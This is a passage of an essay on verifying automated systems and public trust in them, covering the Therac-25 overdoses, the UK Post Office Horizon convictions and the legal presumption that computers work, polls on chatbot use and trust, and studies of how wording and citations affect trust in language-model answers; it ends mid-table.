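Obtaining that second figure means adding a checker, who may need checking in turn, as in Shapiro's endless chain of guardians. The trial suggests that one more link can make a large difference. A team of auditors could take on up to 15 factories a year. If each factory independently has a one-in-five chance of a repeat visit, a team that audits 15 and invents all its figures has about a 96% chance of at least one such visit. The colleges that made the visits never audited these factories, so they had no clients among them to please.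 Duflo and colleagues warned that the colleges might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

Re-checking was possible because a second team with the same equipment could measure pollution from the same chimney ten days later. Similarly, SiteAdvisor could enter a new email address in any sign-up form. A year of teaching or a course of medical treatment is harder to re-measure, and Meyer and Rowan expected inspection of these kinds of work to be mostly ceremony.

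## Software presumed to work, 1984–2026: the Therac-25 and Post Office Horizon

Outsiders can seldom recheck software as easily as the engineering colleges in Gujarat re-measured pollution. A fault may appear only after an unusual sequence of keystrokes, and the only trace of it may be in the manufacturer's files. People have often judged software by how well it seems to have worked in the past. Since 2000, English criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

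### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation machine for treating cancer, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into or out of the beam's path. If the strong beam came on while the target was out of the way, the beam hit the patient directly.

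In 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The Therac-25 took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and a correction made during that time did not reach every part of the program. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which operators had no way to interpret, and they could continue with one keystroke. The patient should have received 180 rads and probably received more than 16,000.

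AECL had reused software from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, which had a good record. Those machines had hardware locks that cut off the beam if the parts were in the wrong position. AECL left these locks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that testing and use had reduced them.

After the Tyler accidents, a physicist in Chicago found the same fault in the Therac-20. Students there had been making similar typing mistakes and blowing fuses, but the machine's safety interlocks had protected the patients.

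Suppose, with invented figures, that the software sets up the beam wrongly once in 10,000 treatments, and that a lock fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. The old machine would then injure one patient in 100 million, and the same software without the lock would injure one in 10,000. A hundred thousand safe treatments on the old machine would be almost certain whether its software was perfect or had this fault, so they were no evidence that the software could do without the lock. The blown fuses were much better evidence. (The Boeing 737 MAX later benefited from its predecessors' record in a similar way.)

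The record still influenced how AECL treated complaints. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, asked whether the machine could have burned a patient, the company replied that neither a malfunction nor operator error could have caused the burn.

### Section 69 and its repeal

While AECL was selling the Therac-25, British law was stricter about trusting computers. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer printout was admissible as evidence only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the contents.

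Judges soon made this easy to satisfy. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2025) describes two decisions of the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. In *R v Shephard*, the court allowed a store detective with no computer training to vouch for a shop's tills. In *DPP v McKeown*, which concerned a breath-testing machine with an inaccurate clock, Lord Hoffmann called the section's purpose "relatively modest", because it did not require the prosecution to show that a printout was likely to be true.

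In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that section 69 served "no useful purpose" and recommended repealing it without a replacement. Courts would then return to an old presumption that mechanical instruments were in order at the relevant time. The Commission expected judges to apply this fairly, so that nobody would be convicted merely because they had no means of getting evidence of a malfunction.

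Parliament agreed, and the change took effect in 2000. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working correctly, the side relying on it has to prove that it was.

*The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (Mason, 2025) argues that the presumption should cover only kinds of instrument that courts already recognise as generally trustworthy, and that computer scientists have never agreed that all software meets that standard. A worn watch usually runs slow all day, so its owner can detect the fault by checking another clock, whereas a faulty program can give correct answers for years until somebody presses a particular sequence of keys.

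### Horizon

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company ICL (later part of Fujitsu), in its branches. Most branches were run by sub-postmasters, self-employed people who had to use Horizon to keep their branches. The software recorded every sale and payment and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less than that, the Post Office generally expected her to pay the difference.

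She could phone a helpline, but Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. To start a new accounting period, she had to pay the money in or declare that it was there. Many who could not pay made a false declaration, which is a crime. According to Elkington, courts relied on Horizon data to convict over 900 people of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself.

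Some people went to prison, and *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes others who lost their homes, families and savings. The public inquiry's first report, in July 2025, found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

### How £8,000 became £32,000

One of the best-documented faults came to light in October 2015 in Dalmellington, Scotland, where a sub-postmistress was taking cash from her main branch to a smaller "outreach" branch.

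1. She put £8,000 in a sealed pouch, and Horizon deducted it from the main branch's cash.
2. At the outreach branch she scanned the pouch's barcode and confirmed the delivery, and Horizon added £8,000 there.
3. The confirmation screen should then have closed, but the fault left it open, as if nothing had happened.
4. She pressed Enter again. By the end, Horizon had recorded the same pouch four times.
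5. The outreach branch's accounts now showed £32,000 received. Only £8,000 had arrived, so £24,000 appeared to be missing.

Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 duplicated deliveries at 88 branches over five years. In 108 of these cases, somebody had already corrected the accounts. These errors were unusually easy to catch because the main branch had recorded sending £8,000 while the other branch had recorded receiving £32,000. If a fault altered the only record of a transaction, there would be no second record to check it against.

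Most branches balanced most of the time, and the Post Office took this as evidence that Horizon was reliable. But prosecutors dealt only with branches where money seemed to be missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 branches each produce 12 accounts a year and that Horizon gets 99.99% of them right. The remaining 12 accounts that year show large losses that never happened. If 24 sub-postmasters steal money that year, investigators will find 36 branches with shortfalls, and a third of the people they suspect will be innocent. Over 15 years, 180 innocent people would come under suspicion.

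### Why defendants could not rebut the presumption

A defendant only had to show that Horizon might have gone wrong, but this was hard to do from her terminal, which displayed transactions and made a duplicated delivery look like any other. The evidence of a fault was in Fujitsu's incident reports and Known Error Log, which most defendants did not know existed.

Elkington lists further obstacles. Courts do not allow "fishing expeditions", so a defendant who asks for documents must already know roughly what she is looking for. Experts were expensive, and legal aid was often unavailable. Sub-postmasters who reported problems were also told that nobody else was having them, which made a fault in the software seem less likely.

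Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, was tried in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She had a computer expert, and her lawyers argued that Horizon might be to blame and that they had not received the data they needed. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Around that time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a fault that the defence did not learn about. It had put the accounts of dozens of branches out of step with the central records, and the staff warned in their notes that news of it could give branches "ammunition to blame Horizon for future discrepancies".

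The Law Commission had assumed that judges would notice when a defendant had no way to find evidence of a malfunction. But a judge who hears of no faults can't easily tell whether there are none or somebody has failed to disclose them. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so nobody independent was responsible for looking for faults.

### The 2019 judgment

About 550 sub-postmasters eventually sued the Post Office together, and their expert obtained the error log and many incident reports. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court ruled on how reliable Horizon had been.

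- The original version, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust".
- Its successor, Horizon Online, was slightly better but still had a significant number of bugs. The version in use from 2017 was far more robust.
- During the first two periods there was a material risk that Horizon itself had caused shortfalls in branches.
- Fujitsu staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years.

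Fraser compared the Post Office's defence of Horizon to "maintaining that the earth is flat". In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, relying heavily on the evidence in his judgment, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute.

Hundreds of claimants therefore needed years of litigation to rebut the presumption. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but most of it went to legal costs and the investors who had funded the case. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, estimates that the Post Office spent over £100 million defending Horizon. A single defendant accused of taking £20,000 could not have fought such a case.

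### The attempt at reform

In 2022 a justice minister told the House of Commons that the government had no plans to review the presumption, because it applied widely and defendants could rebut it. In January 2025 a new government asked for evidence on whether to change it. The Ministry of Justice wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of fraud-detection programs. It proposed excluding material that a device merely records, including text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

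The consultation closed that April. On 11 February 2026, with no reform forthcoming, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. She withdrew it after the minister, Baroness Levitt, suggested there might be another way forward (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*).

Chakrabarti returned on 10 March with a different amendment, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Levitt preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had also campaigned for the sub-postmasters, accepted that this might be right, but said it would leave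 in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable" (his speech is on Parallel Parliament).

On 1 May, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, made up of the judges, lawyers and others who write those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). It approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft dealt with hearsay, meaning statements made outside court, and was intended to make parties comply with conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. When a computer's output depends on information that a person supplied, one of these conditions requires proof that the information was accurate.

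That condition would do little about a fault like the one at Dalmellington, where the sub-postmistress scanned a real pouch containing the right amount and the program counted it four times. The committee also left the draft out of its next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which ministers approved on 29 June and which mostly took effect on 5 October. Those rules left the presumption as it had been since 2000.

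### Would a duty of proof help?

Supporters of a duty of proof argue that the prosecution usually has better access to the computer system and more money to investigate it. The law-reform charity JUSTICE's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) adds that AI and deepfakes make unreliable computer evidence a growing danger. Courts have also had trouble with their own software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions that the courts service covered up a bug in its computers that made evidence disappear or appear to be missing.

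The main objection to changing the burden of proof for computer evidence is that it would make prosecutions slower and harder. Nearly every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, and in 2024 the previous government warned that the change could obstruct prosecutors. If police had to call an expert for every breath test, drink-driving cases would take far longer, with little benefit where nobody doubts the reading. The crossbench peer Beeban Kidron answered that if computer evidence is so common, it is even more important that the law allows people to question it (Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill*).

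Arbuthnot pointed to other countries with stricter rules. Courts in France require digital evidence to be shown reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a statutory procedure for authentication. Their criminal courts, he said, "have not ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament). This is good evidence that courts can function under stricter rules, though it doesn't show that the rules catch more faults.

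The cost objection is strong against requiring proof in every case, but much weaker against the March amendment, which would have required prosecutors to prove reliability only after a reasonable challenge. It is difficult to decide what counts as reasonable. If a defendant must first identify a likely fault, she is in the same position as the sub-postmasters. Kidron raised this problem in March, asking how people could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

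Elkington's objection is different. She argues that section 69 would not have saved the sub-postmasters, because after *Shephard* and *McKeown* the prosecution would only have needed someone to say that the terminals were working, and in the ordinary sense they were. Two other pieces of evidence support her. Fujitsu employees kept signing witness statements in almost the words of section 69 for years after its repeal, so courts often got the assurance the section had required. And during the 1990s, while section 69 was still in force, the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters who used Capture, an earlier accounting program. Flinders (2026), in *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*, reports that an influential group told the Post Office, which was opposing the first appeal, that there was a "clear case" that these convictions were unsafe.

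Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty, often to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge and prison. Rules on admissible evidence do little for defendants who never contest the evidence, although some sub-postmasters might have fought their cases if the prosecution had first had to prove that Horizon worked.

Elkington would keep the presumption and have judges warn juries about computer evidence, as they already do about eyewitness identification. She would also make it a crime to withhold evidence gathered for a prosecution. But the Post Office already had a legal duty to disclose evidence that helped the defence, and did not fulfil it. A criminal penalty might deter some prosecutors, but it would be less likely to deter those who expected nobody to discover the documents.

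A proposal by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, which Elkington also discusses, comes closer to a solution. Once a defendant had reasonable grounds for a challenge, the prosecution would have to hand over known bugs, system audits and security records. If these revealed a problem, the prosecution would have to prove that it had not affected the evidence.

| Rule | What the prosecution must show | What the defendant must do first |
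|---|---|---|
| Section 69, until 2000 | The computer worked, or its faults did not matter | Nothing |
| Presumption, since 2000 | Nothing, unless there is evidence of a fault | Find evidence that it may not have worked |
| March 2026 amendment | The evidence is reliable | Make a reasonable challenge |
| Marshall's two stages | Known bugs and audits, then proof that they did not matter | Give reasonable grounds for a challenge |

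Marshall and colleagues concede that even this might not have prevented the Horizon convictions. It depends on the manufacturer having found and recorded the fault, and duplicated deliveries had been occurring for five years before the Dalmellington investigation. It also depends on an honest answer, and Fujitsu's engineers, who could find faults, worked for a company with a valuable contract to protect. The store detective in *Shephard* was free to report a fault in the tills but could hardly have found one. In a serious case that rests on a computer's figures, the court would need an expert who has the same access to the system as the engineers and no stake in the contract.

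Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, considers both section 69 and the presumption outdated, because police now use software that gives probable answers, including tools that identify suspects from their faces. Such a tool can work exactly as its makers intended and still pick out the wrong person. Proof that the computer was "operating properly" would not show how often that happens with images like the one in the case, which a court would need to know.

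## Chatbots since 2022: who relies on them and who checks

Most people who ask a chatbot a question could have asked someone else or searched the web, whereas sub-postmasters had to use Horizon to keep their branches. More and more people have chosen the chatbot since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. Yet about half of Americans doubt that information from AI is reliable, and about half expect AI to do society more harm than good.

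Pollsters usually ask whether people use chatbots, which only roughly indicates how much they rely on them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash and then ignores the answer has used it without relying on it.

### How many people use AI

AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that daily use of AI chatbots among American adults rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026, and use of AI-powered search results rose from 7% to 15%. The margin of error was 4.1 points for the whole sample, or about 2.6 points for a share as small as 11%. If the 2024 sample was about as large, daily chatbot use probably rose by two to eight points.

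NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) puts daily personal use of AI at 21% in November 2025, almost twice AP-NORC's figure for the following summer. Both surveys drew on the same panel, so the wording probably explains much of the gap. NORC asked about AI of any kind, while AP-NORC asked about chatbots in a survey on where people get information. Someone who has AI tidy up her emails every day might count as a daily user only in NORC's survey.

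The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), from a journalism research centre at Oxford, covers nine countries. In the six with earlier figures, 51% of people had used a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT in the past week, up from 34% in 2025 (Simon, *AI is becoming an information gateway*, 2026). The polling company YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people online in each country (fg-zettelkasten, *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, 2026, a page of research notes). The respondents were not a random sample, and people who answer online surveys may use AI more than other people do.

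| Survey | Who answered, and when | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 1,036 US adults, July–August 2026 | AI chatbots, daily | 11% |
| NORC | 1,090 US adults, November 2025 | AI "for personal activities in your everyday life", daily | 21% |
| KFF | 1,343 US adults, February–March 2026 | Actively using AI tools, several times a week or more | 39% |
| Simon | Adults in six countries, August–September 2026 | Standalone AI systems, in the past week | 51% |

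Use at work has grown more slowly. In February 2026, the polling company Gallup surveyed 23,717 American employees and found that 13% used AI daily in their jobs and 50% used it at least a few times a year (Kemp, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*). By August those shares had reached 16% and 53% (Gallup, *Artificial Intelligence*). Daily use was 44% in the technology industry and no more than 17% in most others.

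A few survey questions come closer to measuring reliance. KFF found that 16% of American adults had used AI in the past year to help them decide whether to see a doctor. Someone who stays home because of the answer is relying on it, with no doctor to correct a mistake. Using an AI agent, a program that carries out a task instead of just answering a question, also involves heavy reliance, but it is still unusual. Simon reports that 14% of people across the nine countries had used an agent for a real task in the past week, while 67% had not used one at all.

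### How many people check

In 2025 the Reuters Institute asked people in six countries about the AI-written answers that now appear above many search results (*Generative AI and news report 2025*). About a third of those who saw such answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never did. Many said they were more careful with answers about health and politics, and checked those elsewhere.

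About 44% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through to the original source, calculated from figures in the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The report gives the share as 4% of people in 27 markets, compared with 19% for search engines, but those percentages include people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% do, and 4 ÷ 9 is about 44%.

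People also click for reasons other than checking, though. About half of the chatbot users who clicked said they wanted more detail. They were more likely to say they wanted to verify the news than people who clicked from search engines or social media. All these figures depend on people's memories of their own behaviour, and people may remember themselves as more careful than they were.

People who ask a chatbot about their health can check its answer with a doctor. KFF found that 58% of those who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. About 12% of all adults had therefore asked AI about their physical health and not followed up. Some of them will have asked trivial questions, and some people who did see a doctor may never have mentioned the chatbot.

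There is less evidence about work. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users told Gallup they now spend less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in mental effort. They could save that time whether or not they checked what the AI wrote.

Occasional checking leaves many errors in place. As a hypothetical example, suppose one answer in 50 is seriously wrong and a user checks a third of her answers at random. In 150 answers, she would get about three serious errors, catch one and miss two. She could do better by checking only the doubtful answers, if she could recognise them. In KFF's 2024 poll, half of those who used AI were not confident that they could tell true from false information in chatbot answers.

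Even a careful user checks one answer at a time. If she finds a mistake, she learns little about how often the chatbot makes them, and other users learn nothing.

### How many people trust what AI tells them

AP-NORC found that 49% of American adults were not very or not at all confident that information from chatbots or AI search results was reliable and factual. When NORC asked, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?", 5% answered "a lot", while 45% had some trust, 31% not much and 19% none.

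People who use AI give very different answers from people who don't.

| What people were asked to trust | Survey | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The information provided by AI" | NORC, November 2025 | 68% | 20% |
| AI tools, to give reliable health information | KFF, February–March 2026 | 69% | 18% |
| News from AI chatbots | Reuters Institute, published June 2026 | 44% | 17% |
| AI's answers to their factual questions | Simon, August–September 2026 | 75% | n/a |

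(The 68% combines NORC's separate figures for daily, weekly and occasional users. KFF's non-users are people who had not asked AI about their physical health, so some of them use AI for other things.)

Small differences in the question seem to matter here too. Simon reports that 72% of those who used AI for news trusted it, compared with 44% in the table. People may think better of the answers they have received than of chatbot news in general. The samples also differ, since the 72% comes from nine mostly rich countries and the 44% from a much larger survey, which the University of Oxford describes as covering almost 100,000 people in 48 markets.

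### Different people give different answers

The simplest explanation for why chatbot use is rising despite distrust is that the people who use chatbots are not the ones who distrust them. NORC's figures make it possible to work out how much this explains.

| Personal use of AI, November 2025 | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust in its information | Expect AI to make society worse |
|---|---|---|---|
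| Daily | 21% | 80% | 31% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 47% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 63% |
| Never | 38% | 20% | 65% |

Multiplying each group's size by its level of trust shows that about 43% of adults used AI and trusted it, about 30% did neither, and about 8% trusted it without using it. About 20% used AI but had little or no trust in what it told them. This explanation covers most people, but nearly a third of users don't fit it.

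The same pattern appears across countries. In Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, India and Nigeria rank highest both for trust in AI and for choosing to use it at work. Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic are comparatively low on both.

None of this shows whether trust leads people to use AI or using it makes them trust it. NORC suggests that each reinforces the other, which is plausible, but one poll can't separate the two effects. Researchers would need to question the same people before and after they started using AI. Even if use does create trust, that trust isn't necessarily well founded, because many medical and legal answers are credence goods, meaning that people can't easily judge their quality even after using them.

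### Convenience and low stakes

People may also use AI without much trust because they have little to lose. Simon reports that 64% of respondents cited faster and easier answers as a main reason for using AI, while only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources did.

Under James Coleman's formula, a person should take a risk if the odds of being right exceed the loss divided by the gain. Someone who thinks a chatbot is right three times in four has odds of 3 to 1. She should follow its advice on replacing an egg in a cake if a spoiled cake would bother her less than three times as much as a good one would please her. She should not change the dose of a heart medicine on the same odds.

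People trust chatbots more on some subjects than on others. In KFF's 2024 poll, about half of adults trusted them on practical tasks such as cooking and home maintenance, but about a third trusted them on health, according to PcMED Project's *US Poll Results*. Many people also treat AI as one source among several. When YouGov asked Americans where they turn first for health information, 8% named AI tools, 24% a search engine and 22% a healthcare professional.

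But people also use AI for serious questions. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that monthly use of chatbots for health has risen sharply since that poll, and that some Americans use them to make their own diagnoses. If low stakes were the main explanation, people who took advice from AI should need more trust in it than people who only asked it for facts. Simon's figures for the two groups are almost the same, at 76% and 75%. This is a weak test, because "advice" can mean what to cook for dinner, but it doesn't support the explanation.

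Reliability also seems to matter more in health than in Simon's general figures. KFF found that 65% of people who used AI for health did so at least partly because they thought its information was as reliable as a provider's. For 18%, this was a major reason.

### Trusting the tool and distrusting its makers

A person can like a chatbot's answers and still think badly of the company that sells it. Americans don't trust AI companies to do what is best, according to Good Morning America's report on a June 2026 Pew Research Center poll. In that poll, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 71% said it would make personal information less secure. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five people in Britain said they were not fans of the AI giants. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?* (2026) reports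 that people on both sides of the Atlantic also distrust the executives who promote AI.

These polls and Simon's survey had different respondents, so they can't show that anyone holds both views, but NORC's figures can. Of the weekly users in the table above, 73% trusted AI's information and 47% expected AI to make society worse. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of weekly users must have held both views. The same calculation gives at least 11% of daily users and 19% of occasional users. Together, the three groups' minimums amount to at least a tenth of all adults. The true share is below a quarter, because half of adults trusted AI's information and most of that half expected AI to make society better.

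Someone can expect AI to harm society without distrusting AI companies, since even well-run companies might put people out of work. Privacy is a more direct test of trust in the companies. KFF found that 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who used AI for health had uploaded some of their own. Only a quarter of those who had uploaded something were very concerned, so many may have judged the risk worth taking.

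Anyone who trusts a chatbot's future answers is also trusting the company's future decisions, because the company can change the model overnight or place advertisements beside its answers. In a controlled test, drug advertisements swayed chatbots' treatment recommendations.

### AI that people did not ask for

People sometimes use AI without really choosing to. Simon reports that 57% of people had seen or engaged with AI-generated answers in a search engine in the past week, more than had deliberately opened a chatbot. KFF found that eight in ten Americans come across AI-generated content at least several times a week, about twice the share who actively use AI tools that often. Someone who sees an AI summary above her search results may act on it without having decided to consult AI, though she doesn't necessarily rely on it.

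The Reuters Institute's data on news suggest that use follows trust more closely when people choose the source. People who trust chatbots more for news also use them more for it, and use is higher in countries where trust is higher. Both links are weaker for social media. The institute's explanation is that people usually go to a chatbot for news on purpose, but come across news on social media while doing something else. As companies build AI into more services, use may therefore come to depend less on trust.

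Employers can encourage the use of AI at work but have not made it universal. Gallup found in August 2026 that 49% of employees worked for organisations that had adopted AI, while 32% used it a few times a week or more. In organisations that had adopted it, employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were 1.7 times as likely as others to use it that often. This difference could reflect pressure or good training.

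In health, people feel pressure to rely on AI because they lack alternatives. Among people under 30 who used AI for health, 38% told KFF that a major reason was having no regular provider or being unable to get an appointment. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* describes slightly higher trust in AI among those without regular access to care, although Wynne's account of dependence suggests they would resent AI and trust it less than others do. Perhaps people who can't see a doctor compare the chatbot with having no advice, or perhaps those who see doctors regularly hear more about its mistakes.

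Much of people's exposure to AI search summaries is unavoidable, but people choose to use standalone chatbots, and weekly use of those rose by half in a year. Most of those users apparently wanted a quick answer, and most of them trusted the one they got.

### Does the public distrust AI because nobody polices it?

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Knowles and Richards offered a different account of public distrust. They argued that people can't assess AI systems one by one, so they judge "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the whole arrangement of rules and enforcement under which organisations build and use AI.

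Following Giddens, they say that trust in an institution depends on three things:

- **Signs** that people can interpret, as they interpret a doctor's white coat.
- **Norms** that people can see the institution enforcing. If it never punishes offenders, the norms lose their force.
- **Power** to act against those who break the rules, with limits on how anyone uses it.

Knowles and Richards thought AI was weak on all three. Companies and governments had published many statements of ethical principles, but few explained how to put the principles into practice, and nobody had clear authority to enforce them. In their view, people distrusted AI because they noticed that safeguards were missing, and explaining the technology would not help.

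They proposed that developers document their systems in a standard form, and that outside auditors examine the documents and have the power to act on what they find. The public would need to know that somebody competent was checking, without having to read the documents, so regulators should say publicly when they have found and stopped a harmful system. If companies awarded themselves large numbers of certificates, trust would fall.

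One of their predictions has held up well. They expected that public distrust would not reduce demand for AI, and so would not push companies to do better. Use has kept rising while about half of Americans doubt AI's reliability. But they expected this because they thought people would be unable to refuse AI, unlike "an app in an app store". ChatGPT soon became such an app, and people took it up largely because it was convenient.

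The gap in trust between users and non-users is a bigger problem for the model. 80% of daily users trust AI's information, compared with 20% of people who never use AI. Missing enforcement can't explain that difference, because both groups live under the same laws and read about the same scandals. The model also fits poorly with the comparatively low trust in Germany, Slovakia and the Czech Republic in 2025, the year after the European Union adopted a broad law on AI. Knowles and Richards could reply that most of the law's requirements had not yet taken effect, so the public had seen little enforcement.

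The model fits better where people are subject to AI they didn't choose, like an applicant whose bank uses AI to decide on loans. It may also help explain why so many people who trust a chatbot's answers still expect AI to harm society, since they can form an opinion of the answers but can't see who controls the industry. The polls described here don't settle this, because they mostly measure how much people trust AI and not why. Researchers could test the model by questioning the same people before and after a regulator publicly penalises an AI company. If Knowles and Richards are right, trust in AI as a whole should rise, even though the news is about an AI system that did something wrong.

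The model also depends on people believing the authority that does the checking. In AP-NORC's survey, only 44% of Americans had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. Since 2024, the share had risen from 26% to 49% among Republicans and fallen from 72% to 41% among Democrats. A federal agency's approval of an AI system might therefore reassure different people after each change of government, even if the agency's tests stayed the same.

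## What users take as proof that an AI system is sound

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice sees the answer, often with reasons and citations, and may also know the product's name, its exam scores or its maker's safety promises. Like website seals, these signals are useful only if they separate good answers from bad ones. Researchers have tested several of them, mostly with models that companies have since replaced.

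### Length and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied whether people can tell a language model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each of 301 Americans saw 40 questions with a model's answers, usually with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some participants were given exam questions and others trivia. Many of the questions were hard for the models, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

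Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations were overconfident in the models' exam answers and poor at spotting the wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong one, they would have had more confidence in the right one about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better, at 75% to 78%, but chatbot users don't normally see those probabilities.

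The researchers then varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Some answers came with no explanation. Participants had more confidence in longer explanations but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could be due to chance.

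Participants also had much more confidence in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure". They could not have known that the researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to how likely the model was to be right.

### Explanations

Explanations would help users if wrong answers came with visibly bad reasons. One exam question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, and it explained its answer confidently when researchers told it to sound sure. When they told it to sound unsure, it gave the same answer but added that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The reasons depended on the tone the researchers requested, so they were poor evidence of how the model had reached its answer.

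*Mind the Gap!* (Keenan and Sokol, 2023) describes a similar problem with software that explains automated decisions. Developers often add a separate explanatory model to an existing system. This second model can produce plausible explanations without any guarantee that they are correct. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that her income was too low when its program had mainly relied on her postcode.

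People who know the subject can still check the reasoning, and a physics student would notice the mistake about the carts. Most of Steyvers's participants lacked this knowledge. In the exam version, they also answered the questions themselves and agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases and the model in 39%.

### Citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. Average trust was 7.73 with none, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust about as much as five.

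Some participants unknowingly received random citations, which were web addresses collected for other people's questions. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their detailed results are less clear. Answers with random citations scored about 0.27 points lower on trust than answers with relevant ones, which puts them only about 0.13 points above answers with no citations. Participants who checked a random citation trusted the answer no more than people who saw no citations.

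The 0.27-point gap in trust between answers with relevant and random citations is puzzling. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it to reveal the address, which they did for 193 of 1,976 answers. In the other 90%, relevant and random citations looked identical. Trust in the checked answers would have had to drop by nearly three points to produce the whole gap, but it dropped by much less. Chance differences between the groups may explain some of the gap. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all these effects look more certain than they are.

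Even the relevant citations were weaker evidence than they appeared. The researchers searched Google for ChatGPT's finished answer and attached the top results as citations. ChatGPT had not used those pages, so they did not show where the answer came from. A citation is most useful to someone who opens the page and finds that it supports the claim, but in this experiment "checking" a citation meant only looking at its address.

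Participants had less trust in the answers they checked than in the others, probably because people check when they already have doubts. Finding a random citation did not reduce their trust in later answers.

Experts may also rely on AI when they shouldn't. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians whose work included assessing skin conditions. Each answered 16 questions with help from a model that cited its sources. The invitation did not mention that some of the answers or citations were wrong. The model made the physicians more accurate overall but also led them to rely on it wrongly.

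### Medical and legal advice

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared answers from GPT-3, an early language model, with doctors' replies on the health forum HealthTap. Four physicians rated GPT-3's answers to 150 questions, and the researchers used these ratings to class 56% of the answers as highly accurate and the rest as less accurate. Other people then judged a selection of answers without knowing who had written them.

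| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Would follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
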